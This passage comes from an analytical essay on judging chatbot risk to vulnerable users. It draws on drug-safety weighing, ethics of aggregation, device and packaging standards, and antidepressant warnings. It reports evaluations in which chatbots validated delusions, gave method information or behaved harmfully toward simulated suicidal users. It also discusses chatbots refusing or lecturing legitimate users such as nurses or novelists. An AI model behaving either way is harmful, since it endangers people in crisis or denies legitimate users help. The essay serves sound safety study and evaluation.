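Those figures depend heavily on the period they cover. The estimated risk of PML at the time was about 1 in 1,000, so a loss of 0.001 implies that each patient with PML loses only about one healthy year. That is reasonable over two years, but a young adult who dies of PML loses decades. At 30 healthy years per case, the loss would be 0.03, almost as large as the gain. The benefits should also be counted over a longer period, though, because a patient who avoids disability early on may stay better off for years. In a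 later model covering 20 years, the loss from PML was 0.06 healthy years and the overall gain over no treatment was 0.80.

IMI PROTECT's *Weighted Net Clinical Benefit (w-NCB)*, from a European drug-safety project, used weights based on preferences instead of healthy years. A case of PML has a weight of 55.9, worsening disability 5.6 and relapse 3.9. For every 100 patients on natalizumab instead of interferon beta-1a, 3 fewer became more disabled and 17 fewer relapsed. The benefit per patient is therefore

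0.03 × 5.6 + 0.17 × 3.9 ≈ 0.83.

We can apply the same weights to each risk group, leaving out the drug's other side effects and assuming that all groups benefit equally. For patients at the highest risk, the loss from PML is 0.011 × 55.9 ≈ 0.61, which is still less than the benefit of natalizumab. The loss exceeds the benefit if a decision-maker gives PML an extra weight w of more than about 1.35. For antibody-negative patients, the loss is about 0.005, so the benefit would be greater even if w were 100.

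### What risk patients would accept

Patients have a strong claim to choose these weights, because they get both the benefits and the harm. Reed Johnson, Van Houtven and Özdemir (2009), in *Multiple sclerosis patients—benefit-risk preferences*, asked 651 people with multiple sclerosis to choose between pairs of imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks. When someone picks a more effective but more dangerous treatment, the choice shows how much risk they will accept for the extra benefit. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate the highest risk the average patient would accept.

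Patients would accept a 0.38 per cent annual risk of death or disability from PML for a treatment that cut relapses from four to one and delayed worsening disability by five years instead of three. They would accept a slightly higher risk of death from leukaemia, 0.48 per cent a year.

In the French study, the average risk was about 0.2 per cent a year, well below that limit. The highest-risk group in the table had 11 cases per 1,000 over two years, or about 0.55 per cent a year, well above the limit. If natalizumab's benefits resemble those in the survey, the average patient would accept the average risk but refuse the risk in that group.

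An average can hide differences in patients' preferences, just as it can hide differences in their risks. Cleveland Clinic's *A window into patients’ perceptions of the risks of multiple sclerosis therapies* describes a survey by Fox and colleagues that found wide differences in how much risk patients would accept. Two neurologists commenting on the results were concerned that so many patients seemed averse to any risk, even for what many people would consider a reasonable benefit. But an unusually strong fear of brain damage is not irrational. Where doctors can discuss the choice with each patient, a regulator doesn't need to impose the average preference on everyone.

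A chatbot company could run a similar survey. It would have to describe the benefits honestly, including the small ones, and report separately on people who have had a psychiatric crisis. The answers would still not settle how much risk some users should bear for the benefit of others.

### Adding up small benefits

The net-benefit rule assumes that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends a similar assumption in *Comparing Harms*, where he considers whether it could be right to kill an innocent person to spare a vast number of people an hour of minor headache.

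Norcross argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would probably die. He also argues that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day, since people will drive to a shop for painkillers even though driving could kill them. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million headaches.

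The argument is weakest where it moves from the first step to the second. Someone who drives to the shop takes a risk to cure their own headache, and all five million people could reasonably make the same choice, but the person who dies so that others can avoid headaches gets nothing in return. One can therefore accept that each driver's risk is worth taking and still deny that it is right to sacrifice one person for the rest.

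T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) defends contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million slight objections don't add up to a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident at a television station has trapped a worker, who is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free the worker only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching.

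A complete ban on adding up benefits would go too far, however. It would mean saving one person from death even if the alternative was to save a million people from paralysis. Alex Voorhoeve, who first set out a middle position in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle:

1. Everyone whose health is at stake has a claim to help.
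2. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. The decision-maker adds up the claims that count, weighted by strength, and satisfies the larger total.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough to count against a claim to life by imagining being the person who has it. He argues that a man could permissibly use his own money to save himself from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life. The man's claim therefore counts against the stranger's, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. He could not permissibly cure his own headache instead of saving the stranger, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

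Many people seem to share these judgements. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4.1 per cent thought that enough cases of either could. Most respondents were philosophers or philosophy students, so the result may not hold for the general public.

Under the principle, a decision-maker would need to know how unevenly the invented chatbot's benefits fall, as well as its harms, because an average benefit of nine hours can arise in different ways. If the chatbot makes the year slightly pleasanter for everyone, no number of users could justify the deaths. If most users gain nothing but the chatbot leads 22,500 people to life-saving treatment, the average is the same and the benefits count in full.

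Critics doubt that the principle is consistent. Suppose enough people with a month of back pain can outweigh one case of paraplegia, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no amount of back pain can outweigh a death. These judgements can form a circle in which each option loses to another, and the ranking of two options may depend on whether a third is available. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Patrick Tomlin argues in detail against such views. Kirsten Mann's *The relevance view* summarises the charge as a failure of "internal logic" and defends the view against it, and Mann (2026) continues that defence.

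Voorhoeve also discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection that the principle conflicts with current practice, and John Halstead's charge that its supporters designed it to fit the examples. Voorhoeve replies that testing principles against confident judgements about cases is a normal way to do ethics. That seems fair, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding, for example, whether a month of relief from loneliness should be weighed against a death.

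### Prospects or outcomes

A decision-maker can judge a risky product by each person's prospects before anyone uses it, or by how people's lives turn out. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick develops a version of contractualism based on prospects. Suppose a vaccine greatly lowers every child's risk of death but will kill one child in a million, and nobody can tell which. Every child's prospects are better with the vaccine, so none has good reason to object beforehand.

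For the chatbot, this approach supports looking at each group separately. A user who faces a 1 in 60 chance of dying in return for an expected gain of nine hours has poor prospects and a strong objection, even if many others benefit and the average effect is positive.

But prospects depend on what people know. Frick's approach would treat the vaccine differently if a test showed that it would kill one particular girl, although just as many children would die. Jussi Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that judging by prospects gives moral importance to irrelevant information about people's identities. In practice, if a company never investigated which users were at high risk, all users would appear to have the same acceptable prospects. The company should get no credit for not knowing, especially if it holds data that would identify the users at high risk.

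Judging by outcomes avoids this problem, because a child who dies has a very strong complaint whether or not anyone could have identified them beforehand. But the same reasoning would rule out vaccines, roads and ambulances, all of which predictably cause some deaths. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. If people can object on the basis of outcomes, most public policy is difficult to justify, but if only expected outcomes matter, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

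Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm that occurs and the risks that people live under. Another way to take outcomes seriously is to allow the risk but compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the prospects view can't explain why victims deserve compensation, since on that view nobody had a valid complaint. Courts that award damages for rare injuries seem to take a broader view, as do many people who support vaccination and also think the state should compensate people injured by vaccines.

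### Extra weight for the worst-off

The weight w in the formula comes from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off. Someone who dies young or lives with severe brain damage is very badly off, so preventing either harm gets extra weight. The amount of extra weight is a matter of judgement, and Voorhoeve points out that with any finite weight, enough headaches will still outweigh a death.

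The maximin principle avoids that result by always giving priority to the person who is worst off, but it is too strict for product decisions. It would block a vaccine that killed one child and saved a thousand if that child ended up even slightly worse off than any of the thousand would have been without the vaccine.

Extra weight doesn't always favour caution. A suicidal person is already badly off, so anything that helps them should also get extra weight. If a chatbot helps some suicidal users and harms others, w applies to both the benefits and the harms and largely cancels out. It has the most effect when vulnerable people bear the harm and people who are doing well get the benefits, as when a feature that makes office work more fun also worsens delusions.

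Some people use an extra weight for a different reason. They think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. *The Application Matters* (2026), part of a debate among statisticians, quotes Koch and co-authors, who argue that a doctor may reasonably prefer standard care to a treatment with better expected results, to "do no harm". Its author had earlier given an example meant to show that such weights can lead to counterintuitive recommendations.

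Giving more weight to the deaths a product causes than to those it prevents can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a chatbot prevents 10 suicides a year and causes 8. If each death it causes counts double, the weighted harm is 16 against a benefit of 10, so the company should switch it off, and two more people would die each year. A doctor might accept that result because of a personal duty to each patient, but a regulator responsible for all 18 people would find it harder to justify.

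### What consent changes

The worry about adding up benefits is that one person suffers for the sake of others. That worry is much weaker when an informed adult accepts a risk for their own benefit, as many natalizumab patients do. Their consent can justify a risk that nobody should impose on them. But consent applies only to the options a patient had, so accepting a dangerous drug because there is no safer treatment does not excuse the manufacturer from making it safer.

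Consent also requires understanding the risk, which is difficult even with a doctor's help. *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge* cites research in which 51.5 per cent of patients underestimated the risk of PML after two years on natalizumab. Chatbot users are in a worse position because nobody can give them a reliable figure for the risk of psychosis, and clicking "I agree" on a list of terms is not consent to that risk.

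A 16-year-old may understand a risk as well as many adults when calm, but judge it less well at two in the morning after a break-up. The law commonly requires a parent's consent for a teenager's serious medical treatment, with exceptions that vary by place. Parents are supposed to accept a risk for a child only if it is in the child's interests, and they can't judge that well if they don't know what the child and the chatbot talk about. A teenager's agreement deserves some weight, but it should not allow a company to expose them to a risk of death for entertainment.

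People with a psychiatric diagnosis can still consent if, at the time, they can understand the relevant facts, apply them to their own situation and reach a decision. People with schizophrenia, for example, can agree to take clozapine after discussing its dangers with a doctor. But someone who believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission probably can't judge whether it is making them ill, because they would first have to doubt the mission.

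People who know they are prone to such episodes could decide while well that a chatbot should refuse certain conversations or contact a relative. That would respect their wishes better than ignoring the danger or banning them from using it. It would not help people who have never been ill, and most of the patients identified in the Vanderbilt study were in their first psychotic episode. Consent to using a chatbot is therefore least reliable among the people at greatest risk.

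### What 24 experts thought

In *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) put the question to 18 experts in technology, ethics and policy. The interviews covered tools such as ChatGPT that people use for their well-being without a clinician. The researchers added six clinicians and clinical researchers when they tested their early findings.

The experts agreed that a tool's risks should be in proportion to its benefits, but disagreed about whether benefits for many users could justify severe risks for a few. Most of those with backgrounds in medicine, health policy and health technology thought they could, provided that the benefits were comparable to those of an important drug and users knew about the risks. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder. The nurse said it has about a 1 in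 1,000 chance of causing a serious skin reaction that can be fatal. The nurse discusses this risk with patients, some of whom may prefer a small chance of a severe side effect.

Other participants, mainly from ethics and human-centred design, had strong reservations. A health technology researcher said that the FDA's approach could lead people to accept the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI on the grounds that most users were fine, and asked, "is that the best we can do?"

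The lamotrigine comparison shows that a 1 in 1,000 risk of a life-threatening reaction can be acceptable, but only under conditions that chatbots rarely meet. A patient taking lamotrigine has a serious illness that it treats, knows the risk, and has a prescriber who can watch for a rash. Cooper and colleagues asked about a hypothetical tool with similarly large benefits, but the trials of general-purpose chatbots discussed earlier found small benefits or none.

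The researcher's reply is also incomplete. It gives a good reason to look for a safer design, but no guidance on what to do if the safest available design still harms someone. Two participants suspected that proportionate risk was too low a standard, but they could not suggest a higher one. Cooper and colleagues offer some possible alternatives, including one based on rights that no benefit could override.

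One clinical researcher thought stigma had made people too cautious about mental health treatment, since cancer doctors accept that some patients in research will get worse. The split by profession may partly reflect what each group sees at work. Clinicians regularly meet patients for whom doing nothing is also dangerous, while designers are used to asking whether the product could work differently. Cooper and colleagues interviewed only 24 people, whom they found through their own networks and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each opinion is. They deliberately left out patients and users, whose views would matter most on consent.

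### A decision rule

A decision-maker can combine the most convincing parts of these arguments into a usable rule, but every step depends on a value judgement that someone could reasonably dispute.

1. **Assess each risk group separately.** Estimate b, r and h for every group that the evidence can distinguish. The judgement here is that a gain for most users does not automatically cancel a heavy loss for a few. Someone who cares only about the total would disagree.
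2. **Leave out trivial benefits to other people.** When one group bears a risk of death for the sake of others, count benefits such as treatment for an illness or relief from serious distress, but not convenience or entertainment. This follows Voorhoeve, and Norcross would object.
3. **Try more than one value of w.** Start with w = 1 and then try a higher value, such as 3, on both harms and benefits to the worst-off. If the answer changes, the decision-maker should say which value they chose and why. The rule gives no extra weight to a harm merely because the product caused it, which some doctors would reject.
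4. **Protect a group that loses if it is possible to identify its members.** Choose the measure that protects them at the least cost to everyone else, and block the whole product only if no narrower measure would work. This assumes that other users may have to accept some inconvenience for the sake of the vulnerable, but not an unlimited amount.
5. **If nobody can identify the group, be cautious and keep looking.** Release the product only if its serious benefits exceed the weighted harm at the pessimistic end of the estimates, and if no affordable redesign would remove most of the harm. This step accepts that a product may kill people whom nobody could have named beforehand, which a strict view based on outcomes would forbid. In return, the maker has a duty to find out who they are.
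6. **Accept consent only from people able to give it.** An informed adult may accept a higher risk for their own benefit. For a child or someone in a severe crisis, the decision-maker should consider what is in that person's interests. This puts protection ahead of choice in those cases, and some older teenagers will resent it.

Under this rule, the FDA's 2006 decision on natalizumab looks reasonable. The drug had substantial benefits, and other treatments had failed many of the patients. Nobody could tell which patients would develop PML, but the register made it possible to find out who was at risk. Since 2012, the case for giving the drug to antibody-negative patients has been clear. Patients in the highest-risk group should probably take ocrelizumab if they can, unless they have a strong reason to prefer natalizumab and understand the danger.

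The invented chatbot would fail as it stands, because nine pleasant hours for everyone else can't justify a 1 in 60 risk of death for the vulnerable group. But if the danger comes from how the chatbot responds to people in crisis, the company may be able to change those responses instead of withdrawing the product, and everyone else would keep their nine hours.

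## Redesigning the product to remove the hazard

A company whose chatbot answers people in crisis badly can change the answers, restrict who may use the product, or tell users about the danger. Medical device makers face the same choice, and the international standard for managing device risks, ISO 14971, puts the options in order. According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a manufacturer should try them in this sequence:

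1. **Safe design.** Remove the hazard, for example by building electrical equipment so that nobody can touch a live part.
2. **Protective measures.** Leave the hazard in place but put a guard between it and the user, or an alarm that calls for help.
3. **Information.** Give users warnings, instructions or training.

The manufacturer moves down the list only when the higher option is impossible or doesn't reduce the risk enough. This order suits vulnerable users because putting a live electrical part out of reach protects a confused patient as well as an alert one, while a warning protects only people who read and follow it.

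After adding a control, the manufacturer must check that the control works and hasn't created a new risk. If too much risk remains and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh the risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, it has to modify the device, narrow its intended use (for instance, by excluding vulnerable patients), or abandon development. Excluding vulnerable patients therefore comes after the manufacturer has tried to make the device safe for them.

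### Child-resistant packaging

A medicine can't easily be made harmless to a toddler who swallows a whole bottle of it, so the usual protection is a cap that young children struggle to open. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 lets US regulators require packages that are significantly difficult for children under five to open but not for normal adults. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) describes the two tests each design must pass, including the words the tester speaks.

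To test whether packaging is child-resistant, a tester gives packages to pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The children have five minutes to open them. The tester then opens a package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them another five minutes. The packaging passes if at least 85 per cent of the children fail in the first five minutes and at least 80 per cent fail over the full ten. Testing starts with 50 children and continues up to 200 if the result is unclear. Up to one child in five may therefore be able to open a legal package within ten minutes, so parents still need to keep it out of reach.

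For the second test, 100 adults aged 50 to 70 each get five minutes to open and close a package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90 must succeed both times.

The adult panel used to consist of people aged 18 to 45, who took only the five-minute test. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) explains why the agency changed it. Among 800 people in the younger age group, between 22 and 64 per cent, depending on the type of package, had difficulty using designs that had passed the test. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left the cap off (42 per cent of them because the packaging was difficult to use), 389 had moved the contents to another container (43 per cent) and 232 had fitted an ordinary cap (59 per cent). In one study of young children who had swallowed medicines, 17 per cent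 of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging but were no longer properly secured in it.

Ease of use therefore affects how many children a cap protects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cap stops 95 per cent of children but 40 per cent of households leave it off. It protects 0.95 × 0.6 = 57 per cent of the children who get hold of the bottle. If a weaker cap stops 85 per cent of children but only 10 per cent of households leave it off, it protects 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5 per cent.

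The adult test excludes people with disabilities that would interfere with it and people who can't open even ordinary packages. The law accommodates them by letting manufacturers sell one size of a non-prescription product in ordinary packaging, and by letting pharmacists use ordinary packaging for a prescription on request. This helps someone with arthritis but leaves a visiting grandchild unprotected.

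Accidental poisoning killed 216 American children under five in 1972 and 42 in 1992. Better treatment and the spread of poison control centres probably account for part of the fall. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had cut the child death rate from oral prescription medicines by about 45 per cent and prevented some 460 deaths since 1974. He adjusted for changes in medicine use and the general decline in accidental child deaths, and the estimate depends on how well those adjustments capture other changes over the period.

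### Cigarette lighters

A lighter has to produce a flame, so here too the designer can only make the product harder for a child to use. Since 1994, US rules have required disposable lighters to be tested on a panel of young children, at least 85 per cent of whom must fail to work a dummy that gives a signal instead of a flame. The mechanism must also be hard to disable and must reset itself after every use, so unlike a bottle cap, it doesn't depend on an adult remembering to close it.

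In a 2002 study, Smith, Greene and Singh of the CPSC examined fires started by children playing with lighters. After the child-resistance standard took effect, fires started by children under five fell by 58 per cent relative to those started by older children. The researchers estimated that the standard prevented about 100 deaths in 1998 alone. A decline in smoking would have reduced fires in both age groups, so the relative fall is good evidence that the design made the difference.

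### Redesigning a chatbot

Developers can design out some chatbot hazards. For example, OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18. But training only makes a bad reply less likely, and a chatbot that will discuss anything can't avoid conversations about suicide. Most chatbot safeguards are therefore closer to a child-resistant bottle cap, which makes harm less likely, than to a casing that prevents users from touching live electrical parts.

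In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, training it to stop affirming delusions and to encourage contact with other people. Clinicians helped to write model answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared its replies in difficult conversations with those of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that they found 39 per cent fewer undesired answers on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance and 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm. The experts agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies, so a good answer is partly a matter of opinion. GPT-4o was also known for flattering users, which made it easier to improve on.

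In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safeguard in ChatGPT that passes sensitive messages to a model designed to handle them with extra care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). So if someone mentions a crisis while planning a holiday, the usual model still handles the messages about the holiday. The safeguard works only if the system detects the crisis.

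Long conversations are harder to make safe, because a harmless-looking question can mean something else after a user has spent an hour describing their despair. Developers can limit a chatbot's memory or the length of a session, so that a delusion or an attachment has less time to build, but a chatbot with less memory can also miss earlier warning signs. OpenAI instead gave ChatGPT short notes on earlier signs of danger, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that updates to ChatGPT improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent when the signs were spread over several conversations. These figures don't show how many unsafe replies remain, since a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise in safe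 responses from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

Parental controls and trusted contacts bring in another person. Like the bottle cap, they work only if someone uses them, so they do nothing for a teenager whose parents never set them up or an adult who has nobody to name. They may still matter a good deal, because in 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

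### Safety can slip between versions

OpenAI now tests its models in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke a bad reply. The table, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the percentage of replies that complied with the company's policies. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
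|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Self-harm | 81.6 | 83.9 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

Unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 18.4 per cent to 3.3 per cent, then tripled to 9.9 per cent in August. OpenAI called the August increase statistically significant but released the model, saying it had seen no rise in undesirable responses in online experiments and would investigate the discrepancy. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported no significant difference on these tests between two smaller GPT-6 models and their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

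Safety scores had fallen before. Soon after the October 2025 update, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored 88.3 per cent on a set of difficult mental health conversations, down from 94.4. One safeguard can also improve while another gets worse. When OpenAI replaced its main voice model in 2026, the self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96, but the emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

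### An audit of nine models

OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, using its own definition of a safe reply. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine models from five companies. They invented 30 users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky act. An AI model played each user for up to ten exchanges and tried to draw out harmful replies. Running each pairing of user and model three times produced 810 conversations. A second AI model scored every reply for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

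Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score at 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Replies also tended to get worse as conversations went on, so a test of single replies would have missed much of the risk.

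The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning, and the improvement was still detectable five exchanges later. But it averaged only about 0.4 points, which suggests that a system that corrected one reply would have to keep monitoring the conversation.

Twenty-seven clinicians checked a sample of the scores. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the AI judge's (r = 0.49), but less with one another's (r = 0.41). Claude models had played both the user and the judge, which might have favoured Claude. When GPT-5 played both roles instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still better than any other model's original score. The audit tested the models through developer APIs, so it didn't cover the extra safeguards in the consumer apps.

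### A comparison of products in a suicidal crisis

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of six chatbots, including two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. Their study, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, came from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. An AI model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow. In half of the conversations the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half they had a plan. GPT-5.4 checked all 960 conversations, each 20 exchanges long, for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or giving information about methods.

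| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, and the therapist character was no safer than the other two. Grok recognised the risk in 85 per cent of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them.

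The products differed more when the person had a plan. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3 to 10.0 per cent, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 per cent. Even the two best products did something harmful at least once in nearly half their conversations.

The differences are large enough that the general ranking is probably right, but the exact figures are less reliable. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but didn't score the conversations as part of the validation, and an OpenAI model was judging an OpenAI product. The study also can't separate the effects of training from those of other design choices. Still, its results make it harder for the makers of the worst products to argue that a safer design isn't feasible, which matters under the legal tests described earlier.

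### When caution drives people away

A chatbot that answered every mention of sadness with a helpline number and then stopped replying might do well on a test that counted only harmful behaviour. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation free of harmful behaviour isn't necessarily adequate support. A chatbot this restrictive would be like a bottle that neither children nor adults can open, and users might switch to a product with weaker safeguards, as adults did when caps were difficult to open.

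People disagree about how long a chatbot should keep talking with someone in a mental health crisis. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the person to continue. Further conversation might help someone feel supported until they reach a human, but since a chatbot can't ensure anyone's safety, it might be more responsible to end the conversation with a firm referral. The best policy may be to give the referral and stay in the conversation, though that needs testing too.

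False alarms add to the problem. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of the 1.35 million weekly users who, at OpenAI's rate, show signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 899 million. It would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million by mistake, so 88 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. This error rate hardly matters if an alert only switches the user to a more careful model, but if an alert ends the conversation or notifies a relative, the company needs a much more accurate detector.

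A chatbot therefore needs its own version of the adult panel. One part should measure how often the chatbot refuses or lectures people whose requests are legitimate but look dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about a character's death. In the other part, people who have lived through a suicidal crisis should judge whether a reply would have made them stop talking.

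OpenAI already tests whether some of its safety measures make its products less useful. It checked whether its safety notes made everyday conversations worse, and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. For GPT-6, it measured safe handling of harmful requests alongside helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reported improvement on the two combined. Measuring helpfulness proved useful, because the company warned that some of GPT-6 Luna's better scores against attempts to trick it might come from refusing too much.

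Only experiments with real users can show whether people leave. The randomised rollout described earlier could test this too, if the company asked consenting users with and without the new safeguard whether they had found help elsewhere. Message counts alone would be misleading, because someone who stops writing may have given up or may have phoned a friend. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer longer conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions a leaked OpenAI strategy paper that counted "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition.

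The packaging rule sets both passing scores before anyone tests a cap. A chatbot company could likewise publish minimum scores for protection and usefulness before testing a model, and hold back any model that missed either. If those minimums had been in place, outsiders could have judged whether GPT-5.6's lower self-harm score should have delayed its release.

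## Warning users with labels

A label can tell users about a risk so they can decide whether to take it. It can alert an intermediary, such as a doctor, to watch for the first signs of harm. It can also state who should not use the product at all.

For a warning to prevent harm, the right person has to see it in time, understand it, accept that it applies to them, and have something safer to do instead. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the warning works for 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent of the people who need it. People who would have been better off ignoring the warning may also act on it, and with antidepressants this may have led to deaths.

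### The antidepressant warning

In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents with depression and other psychiatric disorders. According to the FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, about 4 per cent of patients taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those taking a placebo. The trials lasted up to four months, and no patient died by suicide.

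The attributable risk was therefore 2 in 100, or one extra case for every 50 patients treated. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites another analysis that found 3 per cent against 2 per cent, which would mean one extra case for every 100. It also notes that antidepressant trials have usually excluded suicidal patients, so they provide little evidence about the patients at greatest risk.

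The absence of suicides was only weakly reassuring. If about half the patients took a drug, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the risk of suicide of 3/2,200, or roughly 1 in 730. A much smaller risk would still matter for drugs that so many teenagers take.

An FDA advisory panel voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning on antidepressants, KFF Health News reported in *FDA Orders Black Box Warning on Antidepressants’ Suicide Risks for Children*. The American Psychiatric Association feared the warning might do more harm than good, according to *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients*. The FDA ordered the warning for all antidepressants on 15 October 2004.

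In the warning, the FDA asked prescribers to balance the risk against the patient's need for treatment, and to watch closely for worsening symptoms in anyone starting a drug. It also recommended that families observe patients daily and that prescribers order the smallest sensible number of tablets to limit the risk of overdose. Pharmacists were to hand out a written guide with every prescription and refill. According to Psychiatric News' *FDA Issues Controversial Black-Box Warning*, manufacturers also had to supply the drugs in sealed packs for one course of treatment.

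Doctors could still prescribe antidepressants to children, and experts at the FDA still thought the drugs could help some of them. From January 2005 the warning had to appear in television and print advertising as well as on labels, according to The Hospitalist. In May 2007 the FDA extended it to young adults up to age 24.

### Falling treatment and rising harm

In the first year after the warnings, prescriptions of SSRI antidepressants to children fell by about 10 per cent, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Suicide in children and adolescents* (2006). HealthDay's *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* reports that antidepressant use rose for years before the warnings, then dropped abruptly and stayed down.

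In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and relied on the 11 that met their standards for research design. Howell, in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, summarises the results as less mental health care, more poisonings with psychiatric drugs, and more suicide deaths. Researchers often use these poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts, which medical records capture poorly.

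The warnings were meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely. Only one study had examined whether doctors did so, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. Stephen Soumerai, who led the review, argues that the pattern of harms without benefits "is not a coincidence". He wants the FDA to move the warnings to the routine part of the label or remove them.

No researcher could randomly assign half the country to receive the warning, so studies of this kind usually compare trends before and after it. A common model is

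rate in month t = a + bt + cA + dA(t − T),

where T is the month of the warning and A is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The first two terms describe the old trend. The number c measures any sudden jump at the time of the warning, and d measures any change in the slope. The warning's estimated effect is the gap between the actual rate and the old trend extended forward.

That gap also includes the effect of anything else that changed. Little besides the warning could plausibly explain a sudden fall in prescriptions just after it, but a rise in suicides over several years has many other plausible explanations, including the 2008 financial crisis and the spread of opioids and smartphones. A comparison group that the warning didn't cover, such as older adults, can help only if the other changes affected both groups equally.

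National trends don't show that the young people who died were the ones who had missed treatment. The findings on suicide attempts also conflict. Soumerai and colleagues' review found more poisonings, while *Too Many Avoidable Suicides* reports that suicidality fell after the warning and completed suicides rose. Poisoning figures can include accidents and leave out attempts by other methods. But fewer prescriptions should have meant fewer tablets within reach, so a rise in poisonings is harder to dismiss.

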